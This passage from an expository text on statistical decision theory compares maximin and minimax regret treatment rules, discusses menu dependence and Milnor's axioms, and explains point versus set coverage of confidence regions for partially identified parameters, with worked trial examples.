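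Manski admits that governments did not adopt these policies to cope with ambiguity. Randomized medical trials are a closer comparison, since modern medical ethics permits them only when nobody can say which treatment is better. But trial participants usually volunteer, and a health service that assigned treatments by lottery might not ask for its patients' consent. A planner cannot use minimax regret to decide whether that is acceptable, but can use it to calculate the effect of requiring one treatment for all, which raises the largest regret from 0.048 to 0.08 in the running example. A planner who accepts this increase can still use minimax regret to choose between the two uniform policies.

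The formula also assumes that utility changes linearly with the share treated, which Montiel Olea and colleagues describe as the default assumption in the literature. This assumption fails if one person's treatment affects other people. A vaccine given to half a population also protects some of the other half, so vaccinating everyone does not bring twice the benefit of vaccinating half. Manski gives the example of carbon emissions. A government could set different rules for different firms, but each rule would affect the climate that everyone shares. Minimax regret can still help to choose one policy for everybody. Manski and two colleagues used it in 2021 to weigh the cost of reducing emissions against climate damage when several climate models might be correct.

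Even without such spillovers, the planner may value an increase in the success rate more when the rate is low. Manski shows that minimax regret still divides the population if utility is any continuous, increasing function of the success rate, but the share depends on the function. If utility is the logarithm of the success rate, the share in the running example falls from 60% to 56%. The maximin choice stays the same, because an increasing function does not change which worst case is highest. Minimax regret therefore requires the planner to know how large the differences in utility are, as well as which outcomes are better.

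Squaring the regret doesn't change the choice when the planner knows the identified set, because the action with the smallest maximum regret also has the smallest maximum squared regret. The two criteria differ when the planner averages over possible samples. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) finds that minimax rules for squared regret then always divide the population, however narrow the identified set is.

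### More than two treatments

With two treatments and linear utility, minimax regret assigns part of the population to each treatment whenever either could be better. Stoye (2006), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Incomplete Data and Many Treatments*, found that with three or more treatments it may assign everyone to the same one, even if none is dominated.

To see why, suppose that the success rate of each treatment *t* can be anywhere between L_t and U_t, independently of the others, and that a share a_t of people get it. If *t* turns out to be the best treatment, regret is largest when *t* is at its upper bound and all the others are at their lower bounds. The planner therefore chooses the shares to minimize the largest, over all treatments *t*, of

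(1 − a_t)U_t − Σ a_s L_s, where the sum runs over every treatment *s* other than *t*

Suppose a status quo treatment succeeds 60% of the time and a new treatment succeeds between 40% and 70% of the time. The effect of switching lies between −0.20 and +0.10, so under minimax regret a third of the population should get the new treatment. If there is a second new treatment with the same range, the rule keeps everyone on the status quo, with a largest regret of 0.10. If the planner instead gave a share *x* of the population to each new treatment, one might succeed 70% of the time and the other 40%, and the planner would gain 0.10*x* from the better one but lose 0.20*x* from the worse one. Using only one of the new treatments does not help, because the other might be the better one.

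Making the second new treatment available moves a third of the population from the first new treatment back to the status quo, even though nobody receives the second.

### Menu dependence

Critics of minimax regret most often object to its *menu dependence*, meaning that the ranking of two actions can change when a third becomes available. This is easiest to see when the planner must choose a single action. The table below gives the utilities of three actions, *a*, *b* and *c*, under two models.

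| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Largest regret without *c* | Largest regret with *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 8 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| *b* | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| *c* | 0 | 12 | not available | 8 |

When only *a* and *b* are available, the best achievable utilities are 8 under model 1 and 5 under model 2. The largest regret is 5 for *a*, under model 2, and 6 for *b*, under model 1, so the rule selects *a*. Adding *c* raises the best achievable utility under model 2 to 12. The largest regret then becomes 12 for *a* and 7 for *b*, and the rule selects *b*, even though the utilities of *a* and *b* have not changed.

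When only two actions are available, the rule selects *a* over *b* and *c* over *b*. Yet it selects *b* when all three are available.

A planner who can divide the population avoids this result. Assigning half the population to *a* and half to *c* gives utilities of 4 and 6 under the two models, each higher than that of *b*, and minimax regret would assign 40% to *a* and 60% to *c*. But the example with two new treatments shows that menu dependence can remain even when the planner can divide the population.

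### What the axioms separate

John Milnor's 1954 paper *Games Against Nature* compares maximin, minimax regret and other rules by the conditions they satisfy. One condition, *row adjunction*, requires that adding an action never change the ranking of the actions already available. Minimax regret violates this condition, but maximin satisfies it because an action's lowest utility does not depend on the other actions.

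Minimax regret satisfies *column linearity*, but maximin does not. This condition requires the ranking of actions to stay the same if every action's utility under one model rises by the same amount. In the table, maximin prefers *b* to *a*, because their lowest utilities are 2 and 0. Suppose the planner would receive a grant worth 10 under model 2 whatever action it took. The utilities become 8 and 10 for *a*, and 2 and 15 for *b*, so maximin now prefers *a*. The planner has no reason to change its choice, since it cannot affect whether the grant arrives. The grant leaves each action's regret unchanged, because the best achievable utility under model 2 also rises by 10.

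Milnor proved that a planner who accepts both conditions, along with a few weak requirements, must give every model the same weight and choose the action with the highest average. That choice can change if an analyst lists one model twice under different names, because the model then gets double weight. Such a duplicate doesn't affect the choice under maximin or minimax regret. For minimax regret, Milnor weakened row adjunction so that a new action may change the ranking of the old ones only if it is better than all of them under some model.

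Takashi Hayashi in 2008 and Jörg Stoye in 2011 gave minimax regret more modern foundations, based on preferences as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory of maximin. In Stoye's version, minimax regret satisfies the classical independence axiom, provided the planner mixes every action on the menu with the same third act, but it violates the principle that unchosen alternatives should not matter.

Ellsberg's urn with unknown proportions illustrates both features. Suppose the share of red balls could be anything from 0 to 1, and utility is the chance of winning. A person who can bet on red or on black is indifferent between them under either rule. If each bet is mixed half and half with a bet on red, the choice is between red and a coin-toss hedge, which wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains. A maximin decision maker prefers the hedge. Under minimax regret, both options have a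 largest regret of one half, so the person remains indifferent, as independence requires. If betting on black then becomes available again, the largest regret of betting on red rises to 1, because the urn might contain only black balls. The hedge's largest regret is still one half, so the person now prefers it.

Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, cite Stoye's advice to choose the criterion whose implied behavior seems most intuitive. Manski gives axioms a smaller role. He argues that axiomatic theorems interpret choices but do not prescribe them, and that a planner should start from its actual goals and knowledge. In his view, the reason to use minimax regret is the value of staying close to the best achievable result under every model, and its violation of row adjunction does not refute it.

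A defender of minimax regret can therefore answer the objection about menus. Regret measures how far an action falls short of what the planner could have achieved, so it ought to change when the planner could have achieved more. Choosing *a* forgoes at most 5 without *c* but might forgo 12 once *c* is available, so the planner then has reason to prefer an action that does reasonably well under both models. Adding poor options to the menu cannot change the choice, because a new action affects regret only if it would be the best one under some model.

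The reply works better for actions that the planner could carry out than for infeasible ones. Somebody who prefers *b* to *a* could still get *b* chosen by persuading the planner to list *c*, even if *c* would never be approved. A planner using minimax regret therefore has to decide which actions are feasible as carefully as which models are possible. Under maximin, listing an infeasible action does no harm unless the rule selects it.

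### When maximin and minimax regret agree

Lim and Park point out that the two rules differ in only one term of the game against Nature. Under minimax regret, Nature's payoff also includes the best utility achievable under the model it picks. The planner cannot affect this term, so the best response to any given prior is the same in both games. But the term can change which models Nature prefers, and therefore which models the planner protects against.

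For treatments A and B in the table from the discussion of maximin, the two rules have the same least favorable prior but choose different allocations. Maximin gives B to half the population, which equalizes the success rates under the two models, while minimax regret gives B to one third, which makes the regret about 0.13 under both models.

If the best achievable utility is the same under every model, the extra term is a constant and the two rules agree. X-pox is such a case because, under each model, one of the treatments would save everybody. A maximin planner would also give each treatment to half the population, so the example supports dividing a population but does not favor minimax regret over maximin. The rules also agree when one action is strictly better than all the others under every model.

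In the running example, the best achievable success rate ranges from 0.60 to 0.72 across the models, and maximin and minimax regret lead to different choices. The choices also differ whenever a planner who can divide the population compares a known status quo with a new treatment that could be better or worse. If the planner must treat everyone alike, the choices differ only when the largest possible gain from switching, *u*, exceeds the largest possible loss, |*l*|.

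When both success rates are uncertain and vary independently, the widths of their intervals can affect whether maximin and minimax regret select the same treatment. If a trial loses the same proportion of people from each treatment group, the intervals are equally wide. The treatment with the higher lower bound then also has the higher midpoint, so both rules select it if the planner must choose only one treatment. If the planner can divide the population and neither treatment dominates, maximin assigns everyone to the treatment with the higher lower bound, while minimax regret assigns some people to each.

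## Confidence regions for a set and for its points

Maximin and minimax regret both start from a list of models. A planner who has only a sample must use a confidence region as that list, and the size of the region depends on what it is supposed to contain.

Write Θ_C for a region computed from the sample. Henry and Onatski distinguish two standards:

*point coverage*: P(θ ∈ Θ_C) ≥ 1 − α for every θ in Θ_I

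*set coverage*: P(Θ_I ⊆ Θ_C) ≥ 1 − α

Here P is a probability over repeated samples. Point coverage guarantees that the region contains the true model with probability at least 1 − α, whichever model in the identified set that is. Set coverage requires the region to contain the entire identified set with at least that probability.

Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, prove that set coverage implies point coverage. Whenever the region contains the whole identified set, it also contains each model θ in that set. The probability that it contains θ is therefore at least the probability that it contains the whole set, which is at least 1 − α.

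A region that contains each model in the identified set with 95% probability can contain the whole set less often. Suppose the set has two models, and the region omits the first in 5% of samples and the second in a different 5%. Each model is in the region 95% of the time, but both are in it only 90% of the time. Henry and Onatski note that if each of two models is omitted with probability α, the probability of omitting at least one can be anywhere from α to 2α. The gap can be much larger with more models. If there are twenty, and the region omits each in a different 5% of samples, it has 95% point coverage but never contains the whole set.

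The earliest confidence regions for partially identified quantities had set coverage. Since Imbens and Manski proposed point coverage in 2004, researchers have generally preferred it because it allows smaller regions. Both are still in use. *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring* (2026) uses set coverage for the accuracy of a medical prediction model when some patients' survival times are unknown, and *Indirect inference in incomplete and partially identified econometric models* (2026) uses point coverage. Imbens and Manski thought the choice should depend on the application. Researchers disagree about which to use for decisions. Andrews and Chen base their guarantees on point coverage, while Henry and Onatski argue for set coverage.

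### The two regions for the trial

In the trial of 1,000 people, the estimated success rate of the new treatment ranges from 0.52 to 0.72. The lower end is the share of people recorded as successes, with a standard error of about 0.0158. The upper end is the share who were either recorded as successes or lost, with a standard error of √(0.72 × 0.28 / 1,000), or about 0.0142. The planner extends each end outward by a multiple *c* of its standard error.

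Suppose the true success rate is at the upper end of the true interval. The region misses it if the estimated upper end is more than *c* standard errors too low, or if the estimated lower end is so high that the whole region lies above the true rate. The second case would require an error of more than 12 standard errors, so the planner can ignore it. A normally distributed estimate is more than 1.645 standard errors too low 5% of the time, so *c* = 1.645 gives 95% coverage. The same argument applies at the lower end. A true rate well inside the interval, such as 0.62, is almost always in the region.

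To contain the whole interval, the region must contain both of its ends. With *c* = 1.645, it misses each end in 5% of samples. It misses the lower end when the estimate of that end is too high, and the upper end when the estimate of that end is too low. In this trial the two misses almost never happen together, because a sample with too many successes raises both estimates. The region therefore contains the whole interval only about 90% of the time. *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Stoye, 2009) and other papers use the fact that a 90% region for a wide interval is also a 95% region for each of its points.

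The *union bound* gives a multiple that is always large enough for set coverage. The probability that at least one of two failures occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so if each end fails 2.5% of the time, the probability that either fails is at most 5%. The corresponding multiple is 1.96.

| Multiple | Region for the success rate | Contains each rate in the interval | Contains the whole interval |
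|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 0.494 to 0.743 | at least 95% | about 90% |
| 1.96 | 0.489 to 0.748 | at least 97.5% | at least 95% |

Subtracting the status quo's 0.60 gives regions for the effect of switching, from −0.106 to +0.143 for point coverage and from −0.111 to +0.148 for set coverage. The region for set coverage extends half a percentage point further at each end. In the trial of 100,000 people, it extends only a twentieth of a point further.

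If the planner has to estimate only one end of the interval, covering the whole interval requires the same multiple of the standard error as covering each point in it. *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2025) studies an effect whose lower bound is known to be zero. Only the estimate of the upper end can be wrong, so adding 1.645 standard errors to it covers the whole interval 95% of the time.

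### When the interval is nearly a point

The argument for 1.645 depended on the interval being wide compared with the standard errors. If the trial had lost nobody, both ends would be the same estimate, which could be too high or too low. Extending it by 1.645 standard errors each way would then cover the truth only 90% of the time, and 95% coverage would require the usual multiple for a single estimate, 1.96.

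A planner who used 1.96 with complete records and 1.645 otherwise could get a narrower region by losing data, which is absurd. With complete records and a success rate near one half, the region would be about 0.062 wide. Losing one person's record would shrink it to about 0.053, and it would take about ten lost records to bring the width back to 0.062.

Imbens and Manski remove this jump by letting the multiple depend on the width of the interval. They choose *c* to solve

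Φ(c + Δ/s) − Φ(−c) = 1 − α

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, Δ is the estimated width and s is the larger of the two standard errors. The equation adds up the two ways in which the region can fail when the truth is at one end. The estimate of the nearer end can be wrong by *c* standard errors, or the estimate of the farther end can be wrong by *c* plus the whole width. In a trial of 1,000 people, *c* is 1.96 if nobody is lost, about 1.77 if 8 people are lost and about 1.68 if 16 are. With 32 or more it is practically 1.645.

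Stoye discovered that their proof for the general case, in which the planner has to estimate the width, relies on a hidden assumption. The estimated width must be *superefficient* near zero, which means that as the true width approaches zero, its estimate becomes accurate faster than an ordinary average does. This condition holds when the width comes from missing outcomes. If nobody in the population would leave the trial, no sample has missing outcomes, so the planner estimates the width as exactly zero.

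The condition can fail when the two ends come from different data. If one study provides the lower end and another the upper end, the estimated width may be well above or below zero by chance even when the true width is zero. For these cases Stoye (2007), in the working-paper version of the article, changes the procedure in three ways:

1. If the estimated width is below a small threshold, the analyst treats it as zero when computing the multiples. The threshold shrinks as the sample grows, but more slowly than the standard errors do.
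2. The analyst computes a separate multiple for each end, taking into account the correlation between the two estimates.
3. The analyst extends the original estimates by these multiples. If the lower limit then lies above the upper limit, the region is empty.

The resulting region is wider than necessary when the interval is short but not a point, and the analyst has to choose the threshold.

Imai and Okamoto (2026), in *Uniform Confidence Bands for Infinite-Dimensional Partially Identified Parameters*, call the Imbens–Manski interval a standard tool for single numbers. They extend it to functions, such as the effect of a treatment at every age, with a band that contains the entire true function with the stated probability. They report that Frandsen and Pond had extended it to lists of several numbers in 2025.

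### Uniform validity

Most of these probabilities are approximations that improve as the sample grows. A region is *pointwise valid* if, for each distribution of the data, its coverage eventually reaches at least 1 − α. It is *uniformly valid* if the lowest coverage over all the distributions under consideration does so:

lim inf (as n → ∞) of the minimum over P and over θ in Θ_I(P) of P(θ ∈ Θ_C) ≥ 1 − α

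Here n is the sample size, and Θ_I(P) is the identified set when the data have distribution P. For uniform set coverage, the event inside the probability becomes Θ_I(P) ⊆ Θ_C. Uniform validity means that a single sample size is large enough for every distribution, whereas with pointwise validity the sample size needed may depend on the distribution, which the planner does not know.

The simple rule of 1.645 is pointwise valid but not uniformly valid. Suppose that a trial loses one person in every thousand, and that the planner knows this rate. If the true success rate is at one end of the interval, the region contains it about 90.6% of the time with 1,000 participants, 93.9% with 100,000 and 95% with a million. The rule therefore works at this loss rate once the trial is large enough, but if a trial of a million people lost only one of them, coverage would again be about 90%. At every sample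 size, the rule fails for some loss rate. The Imbens–Manski multiple avoids this problem because it rises towards 1.96 as the interval gets short compared with the standard errors.

Assuming that the interval always has some minimum width would avoid the problem. Stoye considers this assumption often inappropriate, since nobody can say in advance that at least a certain share of people will leave a study. The ordinary bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by drawing new samples from the original one, does not solve the problem because it can be inconsistent when the true width is zero or close to it.

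### Building a region that covers the whole set

Many identified sets involve several unknown numbers and have no simple pair of ends. The most general approach starts from a *criterion function*, which is zero for every model in the identified set and positive for every other model. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes how analysts obtain one from a list of inequalities that the true model must satisfy. They measure how far a model violates each inequality, divide by the standard error, and take either the largest violation or the sum of the squares. For a success rate r in the trial, the largest violation in the sample is

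Q(r) = max{ (0.52 − r)/0.0158, (r − 0.72)/0.0142, 0 }

In *Estimation and Confidence Regions for Parameter Sets in Econometric Models*, Chernozhukov, Hong and Tamer (2006; published as an article in 2007) keep every model whose criterion is at or below a cutoff. The region contains the whole identified set exactly when the largest value of the criterion on that set is at or below the cutoff. For 95% set coverage, the cutoff is therefore the 95th percentile of this largest value over repeated samples. Point coverage needs only the 95th percentile of the criterion at each model separately. In the trial, the two cutoffs are about 1.96 and 1.645. A success rate of 0.49 has a criterion of 1.90, so it is in the region with set coverage but not the one with point coverage.

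The analyst does not know the identified set, and so starts with a rough estimate of it. The analyst then draws many smaller samples from the data, finds the largest value of the criterion over the rough estimate in each sample, and uses the 95th percentile of these values as the cutoff.

The rough estimate should include every model that comes close to satisfying the inequalities, with a tolerance that shrinks slowly as the sample grows. Molinari gives an example in which the first of two unknown numbers can be anything from 0 to 6 and the second must equal 2, so the identified set is a line segment. Two inequalities hold the second number at 2, one from above and one from below. Sampling error tilts the two boundaries, which may cross and leave only a small triangle near one part of the segment. Models elsewhere on the segment then violate an inequality slightly, and without the tolerance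 they would be excluded.

Joseph Romano and Azeem Shaikh published a stepwise version in 2010 that starts with every candidate model. The analyst computes the cutoff that would be right if every model still on the list belonged to the identified set, removes the models above it, and repeats both steps with the shorter list until no more models drop out. The cutoff falls as the list gets shorter, because the largest of a few chance errors tends to be smaller than the largest of many.

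Suppose that five models have misfit scores of 4.0, 2.9, 2.2, 1.0 and 0.3, and that the scores of models in the identified set are independent standard normal variables. The 95% cutoff for the largest of five such scores is 2.32, so the analyst removes the first two models. With three models left, the cutoff is 2.12, so the analyst removes the third. With two left, the cutoff is 1.95 and both stay, whereas a single round would have kept three models.

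Repeating the test does not add to the probability of error. Until the analyst wrongly removes a model that belongs to the identified set, the list contains that whole set, so the cutoff is at least as high as the correct one for that set alone. The first such mistake therefore requires the largest score in the identified set to exceed that set's 95% cutoff, which happens in at most 5% of samples.

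If the identified set is convex, the analyst can describe it by how far it extends in each direction. The *support function* of a set gives, for each direction, the largest value that any point in the set reaches in that direction, and these values together determine a closed convex set completely. Beresteanu and Molinari (2008), in *Asymptotic Properties for a Class of Partially Identified Models*, use this to treat the estimation of a set like the estimation of an average:

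1. Replace each observation by the set of values it might have. In the trial, a recorded success becomes the single value 1, a recorded failure the single value 0, and a lost person the interval from 0 to 1.
2. Average these sets, by taking every average that results from choosing one value from each. The trial gives 520 ones, 280 zeros and 200 intervals, whose average is the interval from 0.52 to 0.72.
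3. Find the sampling error. The support function of the average is the average of the support functions, so the usual large-sample theory of averages applies in every direction. The bootstrap estimates the 95th percentile of the greatest distance by which the true set extends beyond the estimated one.
4. Extend the estimated set by that distance in all directions.

In the trial the distance is about 0.0295, and the region runs from 0.4905 to 0.7495. It differs slightly from the region that uses a multiple of 1.96, because the method extends both ends by the same amount even though the lower end has the larger standard error. When the identified set is not convex, the method covers its convex hull, which makes no difference to maximin if utility is linear.

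When linear constraints define the identified set, an analyst can also loosen the constraints. *Quantile-Only Regression* (2026) does this for data that give only some quantiles of an outcome in each group, such as the median, and so only bound each group's average. The method lowers the estimated lower bounds and raises the upper bounds by enough that all the adjusted bounds are correct at once with probability 95%. When they are all correct, the region they define contains the whole identified set. The range of any one coefficient over this region is then a valid interval for it, though often wider than necessary because the adjustment covers all the coefficients together. *The Linear Programming Approach to Partially Identified Models* (2025) works directly with the interval for one quantity, whose two ends are the solutions of linear programmes.

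### Empty and deceptively small regions

All of these guarantees assume that the true model is on the initial list. If an assumption is false, the requirements on the model may contradict each other, and the identified set may be empty.

Suppose that the planner finds a second trial of the new treatment, also with 1,000 people, which recorded 400 successes and lost 90 people to follow-up. The success rate in this trial is therefore between 0.40 and 0.49. The planner assumes that the rate is the same in both populations, but the first trial gave a rate of at least 0.52.

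A gap of 0.03 could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 0.022. The planner tests every success rate against both trials and keeps those that pass both tests. Because the trials are independent, a cutoff of 1.95 gives 95% coverage even if the two bounds coincide in the population. The region runs from 0.489 to 0.521 and is about half as wide as the interval from a single trial of this size with complete records. If the second trial had recorded only 360 successes, its upper bound would have been 0.45, and no success rate would have passed both tests. Within this range, the region shrinks as the trials contradict each other more, so the estimate looks more precise until the region disappears.

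An empty region at least gives the planner reason to doubt the assumptions. If they are right, a region with 95% coverage is empty in at most 5% of samples, so *Indirect inference in incomplete and partially identified econometric models* treats an empty region as evidence against the model. A very small region is more dangerous, because the planner can mistake it for a precise result. Stoye (2020), in *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters*, points out that a separate test of the assumptions does not help, since the best available test for two such bounds only checks whether the region is empty. He also cites work by Donald Andrews and Soonwoo Kwon showing that when a model is slightly wrong, deceptively small regions usually occur where such tests have little power.

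For bounds with independent estimates, Stoye proposes a 95% interval that takes three steps:

1. Extend the estimated lower and upper bounds outward by 1.64 standard errors, as for a wide interval.
2. Average the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one, and extend the average by 1.96 of its own standard errors each way.
3. Report every value that is in either interval.

The union of the two intervals is valid, although neither is valid alone. Stoye found this by simulation and then proved it. In the example with bounds of 0.52 and 0.49, the union runs from 0.483 to 0.527. If the second bound is 0.45, the first interval is empty, so the union is just the second interval, from 0.463 to 0.507. To cover the whole set, a multiple of 1.96 in the first step is always enough. Stoye advises analysts to keep the Imbens–Manski interval when the estimated upper bound can never be below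 the lower one, as in the original trial. They can check this before seeing any data.

When the bounds contradict each other, the interval covers a *pseudo-true* value, the one that comes closest to satisfying both. Its meaning is doubtful. If the success rate is really at least 0.52 in one population and at most 0.45 in the other, an interval from 0.463 to 0.507 describes neither. Stoye acknowledges this difficulty and weighs it against the danger of false precision. Andrews and Kwon use the same kind of target for models with many inequalities, though *Identification and estimation of dynamic random coefficient models* (2025) notes that their method does not readily apply to infinitely many restrictions. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) gives a Bayesian version in which the analyst reports the probability that the identified set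 is empty and can fall back on the models that come closest to fitting.

A planner who wants to learn about the true success rate rather than a compromise has to weaken an assumption. If the planner lets the rates in the two populations differ by up to 0.05, for instance, the rate in the first population would be between 0.52 and 0.54, before any allowance for sampling error. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) develops confidence sets that similarly limit how far the model's conditions may fail. The result depends on the limit, but readers can judge a limit of five percentage points more easily than they can interpret a pseudo-true value.

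The planner could also drop one of the trials, but the data do not show which. Hounyo (2026) studies this problem in *Inference After Model Refutation*. Before looking at the sample, the analyst lists the possible repairs to the model and ranks them by how much each one gives up. The target is then every value possible under any repair that gives up the least among those that fit the population. If dropping either trial is equally acceptable, the target contains the rates from 0.40 to 0.49 and from 0.52 to 0.72.

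Choosing a single repair after seeing the data can leave out part of the target. In Hounyo's example, one repair allows the values from 1 to 2 and the other allows only 0. An analyst chooses between them by the sign of a sample average whose true mean is zero. Even with no other sampling error, the analyst excludes 0 half the time and never reports the whole target, which includes both 0 and the values from 1 to 2. Hounyo's method instead puts a joint confidence band around all the restrictions and keeps every repair that could have the lowest penalty.

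He applies it to the effect of a country's institutions on its income. The analysis uses two language-based *instruments*, variables that researchers assume affect income only through institutions. In data on 140 countries, a standard test rejects the assumption that both instruments are valid, and the intervals from dropping one or the other barely overlap. The region that allows for either instrument being invalid starts at about 0.75, so the estimated effect is positive whichever one is wrong, but its size remains very uncertain.

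These remedies help only when a false assumption produces a contradiction in the data, and *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (2025) stresses that some false assumptions never do. One example is the assumption that outcomes are missing at random. In the original trial, this assumption gives a 95% interval from 0.617 to 0.683, which is neither empty nor unusually short. If only 20% of the lost people succeeded, the true rate is 0.56, and a larger trial would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

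## When the bound computed on a region holds for the chosen action

A planner who has only a confidence region can still apply maximin by treating the region as the full list of models. In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), Manski called such choices as-if decisions with set estimates, and described the idea as obvious but rarely applied. The planner takes the action whose lowest expected utility on the region is highest, and reports that lowest utility, v, as a lower bound. Andrews and Chen call v a *certificate* if the action's utility is at least v with probability at least 1 − α, whichever model is true. They work with losses, so their certificates are upper bounds, which become lower bounds on utility when the sign is reversed.

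### The proof

Θ_C denotes the region, â the action the planner chooses after seeing the sample, and θ₀ the true model. The floor v is the minimum of U(â, θ) over all θ in Θ_C.

1. If Θ_C contains θ₀, then U(â, θ₀) is one of the numbers over which the planner took the minimum, so U(â, θ₀) ≥ v.
2. Θ_C contains θ₀ with probability at least 1 − α, so U(â, θ₀) ≥ v with probability at least 1 − α.

The same argument works for the whole identified set. If Θ_C contains all of Θ_I, the action's minimum value over Θ_C cannot exceed its minimum over Θ_I. With set coverage, v is therefore also a lower bound on the action's worst-case value over Θ_I.

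Neither argument depends on how the planner chose the action. In the trial of 1,000 people, the region with 95% point coverage puts the new treatment's success rate between 0.494 and 0.743. If the status quo succeeds 45% of the time, a maximin planner switches and reports a floor of 0.494. If the status quo succeeds 60% of the time, a maximin planner keeps it, but a planner who switches for another reason can still report a floor of 0.494. Choosing by maximin only ensures that the floor is the highest available from that region.

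The floor can hold even when the region misses the true model. If the true success rate were 0.75, the region would miss it, but 0.494 would still be a correct floor. The probability that a floor is correct can therefore be higher than the region's coverage. The floor applies to the action's expected utility, which here is the share of the population for whom treatment succeeds, so an individual patient may still do badly.

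### Henry and Onatski's example

A lower bound on utility at the true model requires only point coverage. Henry and Onatski wanted a lower bound on the worst-case value over the identified set, and built an example in which point coverage does not provide one.

Half of a population is male and half is talented, but nobody knows how talent is related to gender. Two models remain possible: under θ₁ all the talented people are men, and under θ₂ they are all women. A planner can offer an education programme to women only, to men only or to everyone. Each talented person who gets an offer adds B to the total benefit. Each untalented person who gets one subtracts B for wasted resources, and each talented person who doesn't get one subtracts B for wasted talent. An untalented person without an offer counts as zero.

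Suppose the planner makes the offer to women only. If θ₁ is true, the women are all untalented and the talented men get nothing, so the average benefit is −B. If θ₂ is true, each woman gains B and the men count as zero, so the average is B/2. The averages for the other actions are calculated in the same way.

| Offer to | θ₁: talent is male | θ₂: talent is female | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women only | −B | B/2 | −B |
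| Men only | B/2 | −B | −B |
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A maximin planner who considers both models makes the offer to everyone. Tossing a coin to choose between women and men would be worse, with an expected benefit of −B/4 under either model.

If the region contains only θ₂, offering the programme only to women has a lowest utility of B/2, so the planner chooses this option and reports a floor of B/2. But the option's worst-case value over the identified set is −B, because θ₁ also fits the population data, so the reported floor is too high by 3B/2. If the region contains only θ₁, the planner offers the programme only to men, and the reported floor is too high by the same amount.

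With α = 0.05, point coverage allows the region to omit θ₁ in 5% of samples and θ₂ in a different 5%. The floor then exceeds the worst-case value in 10% of samples. With set coverage, the region omits one or both models in at most 5% of samples, so the floor exceeds the worst-case value in at most 5%.

### Testing the claim

Henry and Onatski conclude that a planner who relies on point coverage may get a utility much smaller than it appears, with probability larger than α. This is correct for the worst-case value but not for utility at the true model. Suppose that θ₁ is true and the region errs as often as point coverage allows.

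| Models in the region | Share of samples | Offer to | Floor | Utility under θ₁ | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 90% | Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only θ₂ | 5% | Women only | B/2 | −B | −B |
| Only θ₁ | 5% | Men only | B/2 | B/2 | −B |

When the region contains only θ₁, the planner has discarded a model that fits the population but is false. The floor of B/2 is then correct for the benefit people actually receive. It fails only in the 5% of samples where the region omits the true model. If θ₂ is true, the last two rows swap roles and the failure rate is again 5%. However, the floor is wrong in half of the samples that lead the planner to report B/2.

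Andrews and Chen draw the same distinction in the October 2026 version of their article. They argue that if the result depends on the true model, the planner needs a region that covers that model, as in Imbens and Manski. A planner who defines loss as the worst case over the identified set, as in Henry and Onatski's note, needs a region that covers the identified set. The two papers therefore agree once each has specified which quantity the floor bounds.

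The problem in the example comes from using the region to choose the action. Suppose that before seeing any data, the planner had chosen women only. That action does worst under θ₁, which the region contains at least 95% of the time, so the floor exceeds the action's worst-case value in at most 5% of samples. The same holds for men only, with θ₂ in place of θ₁. A planner who uses the region to choose between them can make either error, because omitting a model makes the action that is bad under that model look attractive.

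With more models the gap can be as large as possible. Take the earlier case of twenty models, with a region that omits each of them in a different 5% of samples. Suppose there are also twenty actions, and each yields −B under a different model and B/2 under the other nineteen. The planner always chooses the action that yields −B under the omitted model, and reports a floor of B/2. That action's worst-case value over all twenty models is always −B, yet whichever model is true, the utility is B/2 in 95% of samples.

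Point coverage is enough to bound the worst-case value when the same model is worst for every action. In the trial, whatever share of the population gets the new treatment, the result is worst if all the lost people failed. The floor of 0.494 is therefore also a 95% floor on the new treatment's worst-case value, which is 0.52 if the trial's shares match the population's.

Henry and Onatski acknowledge that they contrived their example for simplicity. Its two models make the same predictions about everything the planner can observe. If an analyst keeps or drops each complete model only according to how well its predictions fit the sample, the region must contain both models or neither, so point coverage is the same as set coverage. The two kinds of coverage differ more naturally when the region is for a summary such as the trial's success rate, because a sample can then exclude one end of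 the true interval and not the other.

### Which floor the planner needs

Imbens and Manski's main argument for point coverage, as Canay and Shaikh (2016) report in *Practical and Theoretical Advances in Inference for Partially Identified Models*, is that only one value in the identified set is true. This seems right for most policy choices. The health service's patients will recover at the treatment's true success rate, and the other rates that fit the data do not affect them. Requiring set coverage makes the region larger and the floor lower, and the only protection it gives these patients is a lower chance of error.

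Henry and Onatski's planner worries about every model that the available data cannot easily rule out. This could be a matter of taste, but it can also have practical reasons. Suppose a committee has two members, one sure of θ₁ and the other sure of θ₂. With point coverage, the floor is correct under each member's model in at least 95% of samples, but in up to 10% of samples at least one of them will consider it false. If the committee needs a figure that both members can accept at once, it needs set coverage.

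Set coverage also matters if somebody can pick the model after seeing the sample. For example, a supplier might learn which treatment the health service has chosen and then reduce its quality in a way nobody observes, within the limits set by the population data. In at least 95% of samples, a region with set coverage contains every model the supplier could pick, so the floor holds whatever the supplier does. With only point coverage, the supplier could wait for a sample in which the region omits a model that is bad for the chosen action, and then pick that model. In Henry and Onatski's example, someone who can pick the model after seeing the sample could make the floor fail in 10% of samples.

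The guarantee from point coverage requires the model to be determined independently of the sample's chance errors. It holds for a model fixed in advance or drawn at random without regard to the sample.

Lim and Park describe acting on a region as a game in which a malevolent Nature picks the worst possibility in the region after the data arrive. The game describes how a cautious planner reasons. If a real opponent moves last, the planner must also ensure that the region contains everything the opponent could pick.

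### One region for all the actions

Analysts often report a separate confidence interval for each action. These intervals may not even cover the single true model with the stated probability, which is a different problem from the one in Henry and Onatski's example.

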